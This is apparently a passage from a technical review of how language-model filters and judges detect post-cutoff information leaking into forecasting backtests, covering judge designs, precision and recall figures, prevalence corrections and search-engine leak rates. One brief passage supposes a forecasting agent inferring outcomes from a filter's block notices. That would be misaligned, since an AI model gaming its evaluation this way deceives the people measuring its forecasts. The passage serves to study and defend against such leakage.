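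One remedy is to read each page twice. On the first reading, the reader knows the question and the forecast date but not the outcome, and marks anything that might come from after that date. The reader then learns the outcome and rereads the page to judge how much of it each marked passage reveals. This works for the rating of a chess player the reader has never heard of, but it does little for a presidential election, where the reader already knows who won and can only look up when each fact became public.

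## How well language models detect leaked documents

A language model can read everything a run retrieved at very little cost. Ma and colleagues logged 333,009 calls to their leakage filter, which cost about $114 at public prices, or 34 cents per thousand calls. A model does much the same task whether it is filtering leaks or judging documents in an audit, so a test of a filter is also useful evidence about judges.

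Five teams have tested how well their language models detect leaked documents. In one test, about four flags in five were false alarms, while in another, people agreed with every flag. The models differ in quality, but some of the variation in results comes from differences in what each model was shown, how common leaks were in the sample, and who decided which labels were correct.

### What a judge sees and returns

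Researchers usually build a judge by prompting a language model with the document and a set of rules, and asking for a verdict in a fixed format. El Lahib and colleagues use gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They give it the question, its background and resolution criteria, the outcome, the forecast date, the scoring scale with worked examples, and the text of one page. The model returns JSON containing its reasoning, a yes or no on whether the page includes information from after the forecast date, and a score.

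The prompt puts the reasoning first, so the model has to list and score each later fact before scoring the whole page. Because a model writes its reply in order, the page score can then draw on that list. El Lahib and colleagues also left some randomness in the replies, so the same page could get a different score on a second reading. Scoring a few hundred pages twice would show how often this happens.

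Alur and colleagues built a judge that reads both the finished forecast and the correct answer, and can use a search tool to check whether a statement depends on later news. It returns a yes/no verdict, a confidence level, exact quotations, an explanation, and a separate yes or no on whether the reasoning could be legitimate forecasting. The quotations are probably the most useful, because a person can check them against the source in seconds.

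The opening of that prompt is less helpful because it could bias the judge. It describes the case as a very confident prediction that turned out to be correct, followed by the question of whether the model had foreknowledge. This framing may account for some of the judge's many false alarms.

A judge that reads only a search result's title and snippet can miss a leak on the page itself. A harmless title can lead to a page that contains the answer, and an undated snippet can come from a page dated after the forecast. Chai and colleagues therefore check twice. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 screens the titles and snippets of up to ten search results in one call, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then reads the text of any page that the agent opens. They chose Kimi for the first check because it is faster and cheaper, and the agent searches far more often than it opens pages.

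Long pages have to be shortened before a judge reads them, and the two teams do this differently. Chai and colleagues cut the page at roughly 12,000 characters, or about 2,000 words. El Lahib and colleagues pass on any page of up to 7,680 tokens (word fragments, so about 5,800 words) in full. They split a longer page into passages of 256 tokens and keep up to 30 of them, using a method called maximal marginal relevance. It picks passages one at a time, each time taking the one with the highest value of

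0.7 × relevance − 0.3 × similarity to the closest passage already chosen.

The second term stops the method from choosing 30 passages that make the same point. El Lahib and colleagues acknowledge that leaks scattered around a page may fall in the passages left out. Cutting the page at a fixed length has a more predictable weakness, because the newest entries in a chronological list often come last. In the database of North Korean missile launches, for example, the later launches could be cut off. Shortening the page does no harm if the forecasting model receives the same shortened text, but if that model receives the whole page, the judge has approved text it was never shown.

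### When the verdict is missing

Models sometimes refuse to answer or return something that the software can't interpret, so the developer has to decide what happens to the document. Ma and colleagues retry failed requests where the settings allow it, then remove any result that still has no valid verdict. In their comparison of four forecasting models, they also dropped 15 of about 61,000 results because the filter's provider refused to judge them under its content policy.

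Murphy, by contrast, keeps any result that the filter model doesn't explicitly mark for dropping. The model receives a numbered list of results and replies with one line for each, so a leak can get through if the model skips a line. An earlier check on the page's date catches some bad results, but not those with an old date and new text.

A filter is safer if it removes doubtful results. In an audit, however, counting missing verdicts as leaks would inflate the total, and counting them as clean would hide some leaks. An auditor should retry the documents that have no verdict and report how many still lack one.

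Leaked information can also get past a filter through the search service's own summary of the results. Ma and colleagues delete this summary when their filter rejects every result. They don't describe deleting it when the filter rejects only some results, although a summary of five pages could include a fact from the one that the filter removed.

### Whether the judge should see the answer

El Lahib et al., Chai et al. and Alur et al. all show the judge how the question resolved. Ma et al. and Murphy give their filters only the search results and the forecast date, not the question or its outcome.

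The best argument for showing the judge the answer is that leaked information doesn't always carry a date. One of Chai and colleagues' questions asked where the Nikkei share index would close on January 23, 2026, and the answer was 53,846.87. If that figure appears in an undated snippet, a blind judge can't tell which day it refers to, but a judge that has the answer can match the number. The answer also helps when the judge's own training ended before the event. El Lahib and colleagues say their questions from 2025 are about events after gpt-oss-120b's knowledge cutoff. If a page mentions one of those events without a date, the model may not recognize it as later information, but the answer at least gives it something to look for.

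The same Nikkei question also shows how a filter's errors can mislead the agent. In one attempt, the filter blocked the pages with the true closing figure but let through a LinkedIn post that put the index at 54,110.5. The snippet had no date, and the figure was the close on a different day. The agent searched for confirmation, found the same post again, and submitted 54,110.50. If the figure had been correct, the filter's rules would have required it to remove the post.

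An answer-aware filter is therefore likely to remove correct undated figures and leave incorrect ones, just as it can remove predictions that came true and leave those that didn't. A blind filter also makes mistakes, but they shouldn't favor wrong evidence, because the filter can't compare the evidence with the answer.

The filter's notices could also leak information. When Chai and colleagues' page filter blocks a page, the agent receives a message that access is restricted. A clever agent might infer that the page contained later information, and perhaps that a prediction on it was correct. In the two attempts they describe in detail, the agent didn't appear to do this and worked from its remaining sources. They remove snippets silently, which avoids the risk.

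If a blind judge was trained after the event, its training data may include the outcome. Ma and colleagues instruct their judge to rely on the supplied text rather than its own knowledge, but they also cite research finding that models can't reliably follow instructions to ignore outcomes from their training data. The instruction is worth including, but it would be unwise to depend on it.

On balance, it makes sense to hide the answer from a filter and show it to an auditor. If a filter wrongly flags an honest prediction, the forecaster loses the evidence. If an auditor makes the same mistake, the forecast is unaffected and a person can overrule the flag. A developer could also try showing a filter the question but not the outcome, so it could keep irrelevant later facts without favoring either answer. None of these five teams ran an answer-aware judge and a blind one over the same documents,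 so there is no direct measurement of how much the answer helps.

### How the judges performed

A yes/no judge's recall is the share of leaks it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are leaks. A judge that flags almost everything can have high recall but low precision. The table gives both measures for four of the teams, along with the share of clean items that the judge wrongly flagged.

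| Judge or filter | Source of the correct labels | Recall | Precision | Clean items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues, judge | People | 16 of 25 (64%) | 16 of 81 (20%) | 65 of 477 (14%) |
| Chai and colleagues, snippet filter | Labelers who did not see the verdicts | 24 of 26 (92%) | 24 of 28 (86%) | 4 of 124 (3%) |
| Chai and colleagues, page filter | Labelers who did not see the verdicts | 41 of 41 (100%) | 41 of 55 (75%) | 14 of 109 (13%) |
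| Murphy, filter | Another language model | 320 of 341 (94%) | 320 of 897 (36%) | 577 of 1,931 (30%) |
| Ma and colleagues, judge | People, for some items | Unknown | 137 of 137 (100%) | None found |

In the 502 search traces that Alur and colleagues checked by hand, the judge correctly flagged 16 leaks, missed 9, raised 65 false alarms and correctly passed 412 clean traces. Its recall was therefore 64%, which is too low for the "high-recall detector" they call it. They also describe its flags as noisy, which these counts support, and its clean verdicts as very reliable.

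Only 9 of the 421 traces the judge left unflagged (about 2%) contained a leak, so its clean verdicts were reliable in that sense. However, leaks were so rare that a judge that never flagged anything would have been right about 95% of all the traces, with a recall of zero.

The sample probably flatters the judge as well, because flagged items were overrepresented in it. In the full set of 4,411 search results, the judge flagged only 236. If the reviewers sampled at random within each group, the full set can be estimated as follows:

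- leaks among the flagged results: 236 × 16/81 ≈ 47
- leaks among the other 4,175: 4,175 × 9/421 ≈ 89
- recall: 47 / (47 + 89) ≈ 34%

This estimate is rough because it is based on only nine known misses, but it suggests that the judge found about a third of the leaks. At that rate, Alur and colleagues' claim that unflagged runs are fairly safe to trust depends on leaks being rare.

Chai and colleagues' test was better designed in one important respect, because whoever labeled the items didn't see the filter's verdicts. They sampled 150 searches and 150 page visits from a single run of 61 questions. The filter caught all the leaks in the sampled pages, but there were only 41. A filter that misses 7% of leaks would still have about a 5% chance of catching 41 in a row (0.93⁴¹ ≈ 0.05). Several of the sampled items may also concern the same question, which would make them weaker evidence than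 unrelated items. Ma and colleagues point out that Chai and colleagues don't say who did the labeling.

Their precision looks far better than that of Alur and colleagues, but much of the gap comes from how common leaks were. Leaks made up 27% of their page sample, compared with 5% of the sample used by Alur and colleagues. Their page filter catches every leak and wrongly flags about 13% of clean pages. In a sample of 100 pages with 5 leaks, it would flag those 5 and about 12 clean pages, so its precision would fall from 75% to 29%. Precision measured in one audit therefore doesn't apply to another with a different share of leaks.

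El Lahib and colleagues tested a five-point scale rather than a yes/no flag. On 134 pages, the language model judge gave the same score as the human annotators 76.1% of the time, after the researchers merged scores 0 and 1. Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This measure counts a two-step disagreement four times as much as a one-step disagreement, so the high value means that most disagreements were between neighboring scores. Such disagreements are less of a concern for an average, but confusing a 3 with a 4 still matters, because a 3 means the page gives a strong hint and a 4 means it gives the answer.

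For score 4, they report an F1 of 0.82. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Judges with the same F1 of 0.82 can differ greatly in ways that matter for an audit. One might have 82% precision and 82% recall. Another might always be right when it gives a 4 but miss 30% of the pages that deserve one. A third might find all of those pages but be wrong about 30% of its 4s.

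Merging scores 0 and 1 is reasonable if the aim is to find leaks that could help a forecaster, because neither score indicates such a leak. But the agreement figure then doesn't test whether the model can tell a 0 from a 1, so it doesn't support any count of pages that scored 1 or more. El Lahib and colleagues also used the human labels to check the prompt while they were still revising it, so some of the agreement may come from a prompt that fits these 134 pages better than it would fit others. Testing the final prompt on a second set of labels, unseen until then, would show whether it does.

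Murphy compared one model's filtering with another model's labels, and no person labeled the results. Google's Gemini 3 Flash filtered 2,272 search results, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast later judged the same results. Gemini had removed 93.8% of the results that Grok classified as leaks and 29.9% of those it classified as clean. Murphy calls the first figure recall, while stating that Grok's labels are not verified facts.

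The filter's recall measures agreement between the two models. A leak that both models missed counts as a clean result that the filter correctly kept. With 40 such leaks, for example, recall would be 320 out of 381, or 84%. The 29.9% false-positive rate is just as uncertain, because some of the 577 dropped results may be leaks that only Gemini noticed. The models disagreed about 598 results, which a person could read in a few days. Checking a sample of the 1,354 results that both passed would show whether they missed the same leaks.

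In Ma and colleagues' audit sample of 10,000 results, OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol flagged 137 as leaks. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the unflagged results. Perfect precision is striking when leaks are so rare, and one likely reason for it is that the rule for flagging a result was simple and depended on dates, not relevance. Ma and colleagues don't say whether the reviewers knew which results the model had flagged. Mixing the 137 with the other 1,000, without labels, would have kept the reviewers from being swayed to agree with the model.

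Ma and colleagues acknowledge that finding no leaks in 1,000 unflagged results is good evidence of perfect recall, but not proof. If 0.3% of the unflagged results were leaks, a random sample of 1,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time. At that rate, about 30 of the 9,863 unflagged results would be missed leaks, and recall would be 137 out of 167, or 82%. Recall could plausibly be anywhere between 82% and 100%.

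This test covers the judge, not the filter. Ma and colleagues did not measure how many permissible results the filter discarded, and one of their examples shows that it sometimes discarded them for no good reason.

### Three documented errors

In that example, the question was which book series would be finalists for the 2026 Hugo Awards for science fiction, and the last permitted day was April 15, 2026. The filter wrongly removed a page from September 2025 because it classified that date as later than April 2026. The forecasting model searched four times, received four usable results out of a possible twenty, and named only one of the four correct series. The missing page might not have improved the forecast.

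Ordinary software doesn't make this mistake, so a judge could list every date it finds and what each one refers to, and a line of code could then compare the dates with the limit. The judge would still have to decide whether each date refers to something that happened or something that was only scheduled, because that requires understanding the text.

In the miss involving the film *Hoppers*, the search engine wrongly dated the result April 17, 2019. According to Chai and colleagues, the page's URL contained a date after the cutoff, which their rules cover, but the filter overlooked it. The filter also failed to connect the answer in its prompt with the same title at the top of the weekend ranking, which takes some knowledge of how the weekly chart works. The main reason for showing a judge the answer is to catch indirect spoilers like this one.

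It is less certain that the snippet was a leak. Its text is dated March 16, 2026, and the question was about the chart on March 19. If the cutoff was the day before the chart date, as in the Nikkei question, the ranking was already public and a forecaster could have used it legitimately. Part of the problem would then be that the question was nearly settled when the forecast was due.

In the *Bugonia* case, the page filter blocked *Variety*'s Oscar predictions on the ground that they strongly implied a nomination. The mistake is partly due to the prompt, which tells the model to block a page that strongly implies the answer but to pass one that contains only previews or speculation. A list of final predictions fits both descriptions, and the prompt gives neither rule priority. The instructions for snippets are clearer because they explicitly exempt previews and speculation that don't settle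 the question.

Chai and colleagues tuned their filter to block pages when in doubt. They accept that it wrongly blocks some because they consider a missed leak, which lets the agent copy the answer, far more harmful. The same preference suits an audit if people review the flags afterwards. Reviewers can discard false alarms quickly, but to find missed leaks they have to read large numbers of pages that the judge passed.

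### Why the models should be different

A backtest can use language models to forecast, filter and audit. Using one model for all three tasks is convenient, but a mistake it makes in one is then likely to recur in the others.

El Lahib and colleagues list as a limitation that they used gpt-oss-120b both to score pages and to forecast from them, so the same error could affect both steps. Suppose a page reports that a bill "passed" when it had only cleared a committee. As the judge, the model might misread this as the answer and score the page 4. As the forecaster, it might misread the sentence the same way and assign a probability near 100% to yes. If the bill later became law, the result would look like a clear case of a leak improving a forecast, even though the page had not revealed the outcome.

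Using a judge that resembles the forecaster makes some sense, because a leak that the forecaster can't recognize won't help it. But the audit would then find only the leaks that such a judge can detect, and it could give false reassurance if a developer later ran a stronger forecaster on the same pages.

The case for separating the filter from the auditor is stronger. If one model does both jobs under similar instructions, the audit will tend to miss the same leaks as the filter. With identical prompts and no randomness, the audit would find no leaks, however many the filter had missed.

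Both teams that audited their own filters used another company's model for the audit. Murphy had Grok check Gemini, and Ma and colleagues had GPT 6.1 Sol check a filter built on Alibaba's Qwen models. Models used for filtering were sometimes also used for forecasting. Gemini 3 Flash made forecasts in some of Murphy's experiments, and Chai and colleagues used Kimi in their filter and tested Kimi K2.5 as one of the forecasting models behind it.

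The filter and the auditor can miss the same leaks even if they are different models. Suppose a set of documents contains 100 leaks and each model misses 10 of them. About one leak would get past both models if their errors were independent, but all 10 could if the models failed on the same pages. Murphy describes Grok as only "somewhat uncorrelated" with the filter and gives no measure of how much their errors overlap.

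The two models probably miss some of the same leaks. Companies train their models on much of the same web text, so the models are likely to have similar gaps in what they know. A model that doesn't know how a box-office chart works will miss the *Hoppers* spoiler, whichever company built it. The two models also usually read the same saved text. If that text lacks a date, or if the software cut off the passage with the leak, changing the model won't help.

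Comparing the models' verdicts won't reveal the errors they share either. Murphy noticed the pages about Dijon and Ethiopia because the filter and the auditor disagreed about them. When both make the same mistake, their verdicts match, so the page appears to be classified correctly.

To find leaks that both models missed, people have to check documents that both models passed. Ma and colleagues checked 1,000 results that neither the Qwen filter nor the GPT audit had flagged, and found no leaks. This is the best available evidence that two different models rarely miss the same leak, at least when the leak is an event that can be dated. They warn that a check of the text can miss claims whose timing is only implied, and human reviewers reading the same text could easily miss them too.

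## Estimating the true leak rate from imperfect flags

When leaks are rare, the share of documents that a judge flags is usually much higher than the true document leak rate, because the judge wrongly flags some of the many clean documents.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 retrieved documents are leaks. The judge has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so it correctly passes 95% of clean documents. It flags 90 of the leaks and 495 of the 9,900 clean documents. The flagged share is 5.85%, almost six times the true rate of 1%, and about 85% of the flags are false alarms. If there were no leaks, the same judge would still flag 5% of the documents.

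Counting questions instead of documents makes this worse. If each question has 50 clean documents and the judge wrongly flags each one with an independent 5% probability, about 92% of questions will have at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92).

The share of documents flagged can also be too low, because when leaks are common the judge may miss more leaks than it raises false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the true leak rate at which the two kinds of error cancel, which is one in three for this judge.

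### The standard correction

Medical researchers face the same problem when they use an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, Rogan and Gladen (1978) showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence and gave the adjustment that Lee and colleagues now apply to language models.

The flagged documents consist of the leaks that the judge caught and the clean documents that it flagged by mistake:

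flagged share = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

For the judge above, this is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85, or 1%. The numerator subtracts the share of documents the judge would flag even with no leaks. The denominator adjusts for the judge's errors and is also a common measure of a test's quality, called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags leaks and clean documents equally often, in which case the flags can't be used to estimate the leak rate.

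The correction is exact if the auditor knows the judge's recall and specificity. In practice, the auditor has to estimate both from human-labeled documents, and when leaks are rare, a small error in specificity changes the estimated leak rate substantially. The same flags would imply a leak rate of 1.6% if this judge's specificity were 95.5% instead of 95%, and 0.4% if it were 94.5%.

Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

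[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × s(1 − s)/m₀ + θ² × r(1 − r)/m₁] / J²,

where p is the flagged share of n documents, θ is the corrected rate, s is specificity estimated from m₀ clean documents, and r is recall estimated from m₁ leaks. At a leak rate of 1%, the factor (1 − θ)² is about 0.98 and θ² is 0.0001, so nearly all the uncertainty from hand labeling comes from specificity. If people had labeled 200 clean documents and 50 leaks, the 95% interval around the 1% estimate would be about ±3.6 percentage points. With 5,000 clean documents, it would still be about ±0.9.

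Edwards, Zivich and colleagues give a real example in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. In a survey in East Africa, 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, but the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the estimate of specificity came from only 32 uninfected people.

Dividing by J² also makes the correction unstable for weak judges, and J can vary with the material. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had one language model grade biology answers from two others. The judge's J was 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on the other's. Fiedler found that using one set of error rates for two models can make the better model appear clearly worse. An auditor who compares two search engines should therefore measure the judge's errors separately on each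 engine's results.

### Where the 1.65% comes from

Alur and colleagues recognize that their raw flags overstate the leak rate, and estimate that about 1.65% of search results contain information from after the forecast date. Readers can check this estimate using the published counts.

In the 502 hand-checked traces, the judge flagged 16.1%, with a recall of 64% and a specificity of 86.4%. Treating the traces as a plain random sample, the correction gives

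(0.161 + 0.864 − 1) / (0.640 + 0.864 − 1) ≈ 5.0%.

This necessarily equals the 25 confirmed leaks divided by 502, because the error rates and the flagged share come from the same traces.

But the sample contains far too many flagged items, since the judge flagged only 236 of the full set of 4,411 responses, or 5.35%. The appendix goes from these flags to 1.65% in three steps:

1. Multiply the 236 flags by the sample's precision, 16/81, to get about 47 true leaks.
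2. Assume that these 47 are 64% of all leaks, because recall in the sample was 64%. This implies about 26 missed leaks.
3. Divide the total of 73 by 4,411 to get 1.65%.

If reviewers check a larger share of flagged items than of unflagged ones, recall comes out too high and specificity too low, because the sample contains too few of the unflagged items, where the misses are. Precision remains valid, as does the share of leaks among unflagged items. Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias, and *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) explains it.

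In the paper's example, an algorithm flags 100 of 1,100 patients for a disease. Reviewers check 50 flagged patients and find 49 cases, then check 50 unflagged patients and find 3. Scaling each sample up to its full group gives 98 cases among the flagged patients and 60 among the unflagged, so recall is 98/158, or 62%. Pooling the samples without scaling would overstate recall as 49/52, or 94%.

The same adjustment gives about 136 leaks in the responses of Alur and colleagues (47 flagged and 89 missed), a rate of 3.1%. Any valid weighting of the flagged and unflagged groups must give at least 2.1%, the leak rate among the unflagged traces (9 of 421), because the rate among the flagged traces is higher. The published estimate implies that only 0.6% of unflagged responses contain a missed leak. If that were right, fewer than one in 500 samples of 421 would contain nine or more.

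| Method | Calculation | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw flags, full set | 236 / 4,411 | 5.35% |
| Hand count, treated as a random sample | 25 / 502 | 5.0% |
| Correction on the full set, with the sample's recall and specificity | (0.0535 + 0.864 − 1) / 0.504 | −16% |
| Alur and colleagues, published estimate | (47 + 26) / 4,411 | 1.65% |
| Flagged and unflagged groups reweighted | (47 + 89) / 4,411 | 3.1% |

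The negative rate in the table is impossible, and Edwards and colleagues point out that an impossible result means the error rates don't fit the data. A judge with 86.4% specificity would flag at least 13.6% of clean responses, but this one flagged only 5.35% of all responses.

The low estimate comes from the sampling rather than from a change of unit. Alur and colleagues call the hand-checked items "traces", the 4,411 items "responses", and the final figure a share of "search results". If a trace contains several results, one leak could count against the whole trace but only one of its results, so converting between these units could have lowered the estimate. The appendix makes no such conversion, and applying the rates from the traces directly to the responses is enough to produce 1.65%.

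The report doesn't define the three terms, so they may refer to different things. If they do, neither 1.65% nor 3.1% is reliable, because the precision measured on traces might not apply to single results. If they mean the same thing, 3.1% is the better estimate, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 5% after allowing for sampling error in the two groups of hand-checked traces.

### Checking what the judge passed

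With rare leaks, it is usually better to have people read the flagged documents than to subtract an estimated number of false alarms. People also read a random sample of the unflagged documents, and the auditor combines the results:

leak rate = flagged share × precision + unflagged share × miss rate,

where the miss rate is the share of unflagged documents that are leaks.

In the example with 585 flags, reviewers could read every flagged document and 1,000 of the other 9,415. This would give an estimate of the leak rate to within about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.9 when people labeled 5,000 clean documents only to measure specificity.

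Ma and colleagues used this design. Their published rate of 1.37% is the 137 confirmed flags divided by 10,000 results, with nothing added for misses. But finding no leaks in 1,000 unflagged results still allows a miss rate of up to 0.3% at 95% confidence. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of documents checked.

This allows for about 30 missed leaks, which would raise the leak rate to about 1.7%. Reviewers would have to check 3,000 unflagged results and again find no leaks to lower the upper limit on the miss rate to 0.1%, or about 10 missed leaks.

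This range applies to the 10,000 sampled results. The rate among all the results that passed the filters is less certain, because another random sample might have contained more or fewer than 137 flagged leaks. This widens the range by about 0.2 percentage points in each direction, so a cautious upper limit is 1.9%.

One missed leak in the 1,000 would have represented about 10 in the full sample. The estimated leak rate would have risen only from 1.37% to 1.47%, but the judge's recall would have fallen from 100% to 93%. Recall can be even less stable in smaller studies. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) describes a cervical cancer study that reported a corrected recall of 100%. One missed case would have reduced it to 70%. An audit should therefore report how many misses its reviewers found, along with any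 percentage based on them.

### Leaks that come in groups

Leaks tend to cluster. If a search returns a constantly updated page, similar searches on the same question will probably return it too. In the benchmark of Ma and colleagues, 27 model configurations attempted each question three times, so one bad page could appear in dozens of attempts. A single page, such as a list of chess ratings for many players, can also affect several questions. Forty copies of one leaked page therefore provide little more information than a single copy about how often leaks would occur on new questions.

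Treating those copies as independent makes an interval too narrow. Survey statisticians measure the effect with a formula from Kish, which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the cultural values of language models, gives as

design effect = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1).

Here n̄ is the average number of documents per question, and ρ measures how similar documents on the same question are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The design effect multiplies the variance, so the interval widens by a factor equal to the square root of the design effect.

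Ma and colleagues sampled 10,000 results from 300 questions, or about 33 per question. They don't report ρ. If ρ were 0.1, the design effect would be 4.2, and the 10,000 results would be equivalent to about 2,400 independent ones. The interval around 1.37% would widen from 1.1–1.6% to about 0.9–1.8%, before allowing for missed leaks.

The right interval depends on what the auditor wants to estimate. *GYROval* cites work by Abadie and colleagues showing that the need for clustering depends on how the sample was drawn, not just on whether items resemble each other. Ma and colleagues drew results at random from all those that passed the filters, so the narrower interval is appropriate for the leak rate in that benchmark. Predicting the rate on new questions requires the wider interval, because the 300 questions are then the sample.

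An auditor can avoid estimating ρ by resampling whole questions, which the software library *evalci* (2026) can do. It draws questions at random with replacement, keeps every document for each one, and recalculates the leak rate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the rates forms the interval. Ma and colleagues use this method for their forecasting scores but give no interval for the leak rate.

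Resampling fails when reviewers have found no leaks, because every repetition gives an estimate of zero. It is also unreliable with few questions. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for a related method, and Chai and colleagues' audit covered only 61 questions.

### When another model is the reference

Murphy reports that a second model, Grok, audited the 1,375 search results that the leakage filter had kept and flagged 21 of them (1.5%). Without human labels, there are no error rates to put into the correction formula.

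The 1.5% is therefore a rate of disagreement between two models, and it is consistent with very different leak rates. If Grok wrongly flags 1.5% of clean results, about 21 flags would appear even if there were no leaks. If every flag is correct but Grok finds only half the leaks, the true rate is about 3%.

People could confirm or rule out the first possibility by reading 21 results, which would take an hour or two. To address the second, they would also need to read a sample of the results that both models passed. Finding no leaks in 300 of them would put an upper bound of about 1% on the miss rate, which is too loose to confirm a leak rate of 1.5%.

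A model's flags can still help compare two versions of a filter. If the auditing model's error rates are the same for both, the difference in flagged shares equals the difference in true leak rates multiplied by J. The comparison then correctly shows which version leaks less but understates the difference. However, Fiedler's results show that the error rates may not stay the same. A new filter could remove the obvious leaks and leave the ones that the auditing model can't recognize, so the flagged share would fall by more than J times the drop in the true leak rate.

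### Telling 1% from 2%

Suppose a developer wants to know whether one system leaks at 1% and another at 2%. The usual calculation sets a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With perfect labels and independent documents, each system needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300 documents.

The developer would expect about 23 leaks from one system and 46 from the other. Testing a single system against a fixed benchmark of 1% takes only about 1,000 documents. By this standard, Murphy's audit is too small to compare two systems. Even if Grok's labels were perfect, 21 leaks in 1,375 results would be consistent with a rate between 1.0% and 2.3% on similar material.

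The difference between the two systems is much harder to detect from a judge's flags. The judge with 90% recall and 95% specificity would flag 5.85% of one system's documents and 6.70% of the other's. Detecting that difference takes about 12,800 documents per system, even if the judge's error rates are known exactly and are the same for both.

Clustering raises the required sample sizes again. With perfect labels, 10 documents per question and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so each system needs about 4,400 documents from 440 questions. With 33 documents per question, each system needs about 9,700 documents from just under 300 questions. Running both systems on the same questions can reduce these totals, because some questions are prone to leaks whichever system searches for them.

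Retrieving more documents can't fully make up for having too few questions. As the number of documents per question grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of questions divided by ρ. With 200 questions and a ρ of 0.1, that limit is 2,000, below the 2,300 required.

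## Leak rates reported for search engines and forecasting agents

Published leak rates range from about 1% to almost 50% of retrieved documents. Much of this variation comes from auditors checking at different stages of filtering. Most audits found information from after the forecast date in 15% to 35% of documents when a search engine's date filter was the only safeguard. They found it in about 1.5% of documents when a leakage filter had also screened the text.

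### Google and DuckDuckGo

El Lahib and colleagues ran the largest audit of search engines. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, a language model wrote 10 to 20 queries, and the team fetched about 100 pages that Google's date filter placed before the day the question opened. They repeated this on DuckDuckGo, which gave usable results for 389 questions. The judge found later information in 12,903 of 38,879 Google pages (33.2%) and 11,898 of 34,454 DuckDuckGo pages (34.5%).

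At least one page revealed the answer (a leakage score of 4) for 41.0% of questions searched on Google and 54.8% on DuckDuckGo. Including pages with major hints raises these figures to 71.0% and 81.2%.

Few individual pages revealed the answer. El Lahib and colleagues don't publish the share of pages that scored 4, but one of their experiments allows a rough estimate. It used 93 questions from 2025 that each had at least one answer-revealing Google page, with an average of 2.6 such pages per question. If that average held for all 161 affected questions, about 420 of the 38,879 pages (1.1%) revealed an answer.

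### Older questions leak more

Pages retrieved for older questions were much more likely to contain later information. On Google, the share was 46.3% for questions that opened in 2021, 46.5% for 2022, 34.5% for 2023 and 26.6% for 2025 (the dataset has none from 2024). DuckDuckGo's rates were within about three percentage points of Google's in every year. Google's overall rate of 33.2% is weighted towards the 2025 questions, which supplied 58% of its pages. Weighting the four years equally would raise it to about 38%.

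El Lahib and colleagues attribute the fall to page updates, since a page from before 2021 has had longer to change than one from before 2025. That is probably the main reason, but the judge may also have missed more undated facts for the 2025 questions, which come after its knowledge cutoff. The rates for the early years are also based on few questions, roughly 40 for 2021 and 70 for 2022.

If updates are the main cause of leaks, a leak rate goes out of date. A developer who audits a set of 2025 questions now and repeats the searches in 2029 would probably find more leaks and need a new audit.

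### Four search services and a live control

Most audits can't show how many documents their judge would flag if there were no leaks. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, measured this by recording search results before the outcomes existed. From September 14, 2026, they queried four commercial search services every two days on 150 open questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi.

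After the outcomes were known, they took 60 of the questions and repeated two queries from the last recording before each event. One query asked for current news, and the other asked for reasons why the likely outcome might not happen. They ran each query without a date limit and, where possible, again with the service's own filter for pages published before the recording. A judge given the outcome flagged any result with information from after the recording, whatever the date on the page. A question counted as revealed if its flagged results stated or nearly stated the outcome.

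| Search results | Results flagged, no date filter | Results flagged, date filter | Questions revealed, no date filter | Questions revealed, date filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded live | 3% | Not applicable | 10% | Not applicable |
| Tavily, searched later | 42% | 18% | 87% | 60% |
| Exa, searched later | 31% | 27% | 90% | 92% |
| Serper (Google results), searched later | 32% | 17% | 73% | 43% |
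| Parallel, searched later | 37% | No suitable filter | 90% | No suitable filter |

The live results can't contain later information, yet the judge flagged 3% of them. According to Tao and colleagues, most of the flagged results reported outcomes that were already public, such as a review score that had passed the question's threshold. Others were plain mistakes, such as an article about an earlier game. Other teams report a lower rate after filtering, about 1.5%, so unchecked flags at that level could all be false alarms.

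The date filters failed in different ways. Exa removed every result it had dated after the limit but let through undated ones, which made up 61% of its results. 12% of Serper's filtered results were still dated after the limit. Tavily attached no dates, so nobody could check its filter.

Dropping every undated page would remove 63.2% of the documents in the full collection. Of the dates on the remaining 36.8%, 6.7% were later than the day of retrieval, mostly on previews and box-score pages that carried the date of the coming event.

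The share of questions revealed is very high for forecast dates that were normally within two days of the event. The subject matter probably explains much of this. More than half of the recordings were for questions about sports matches, and the leaked results were mostly final scores, earnings releases and product changelogs. A search for news about a match will usually find the score once the match is over. Exa's 92% is therefore a poor guide to leak rates on slower political questions, but it shows that a recent forecast date doesn't guarantee a low leak rate.

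### What agents retrieved

Murphy reports rates on both sides of a leakage filter. The agent searched Brave with a date filter, and the auditing model flagged 341 of all 2,272 results (15.0%) but only 21 of the 1,375 that the leakage filter kept (1.5%). (The text of the paper gives 1,377, but the published counts add up to 1,375.)

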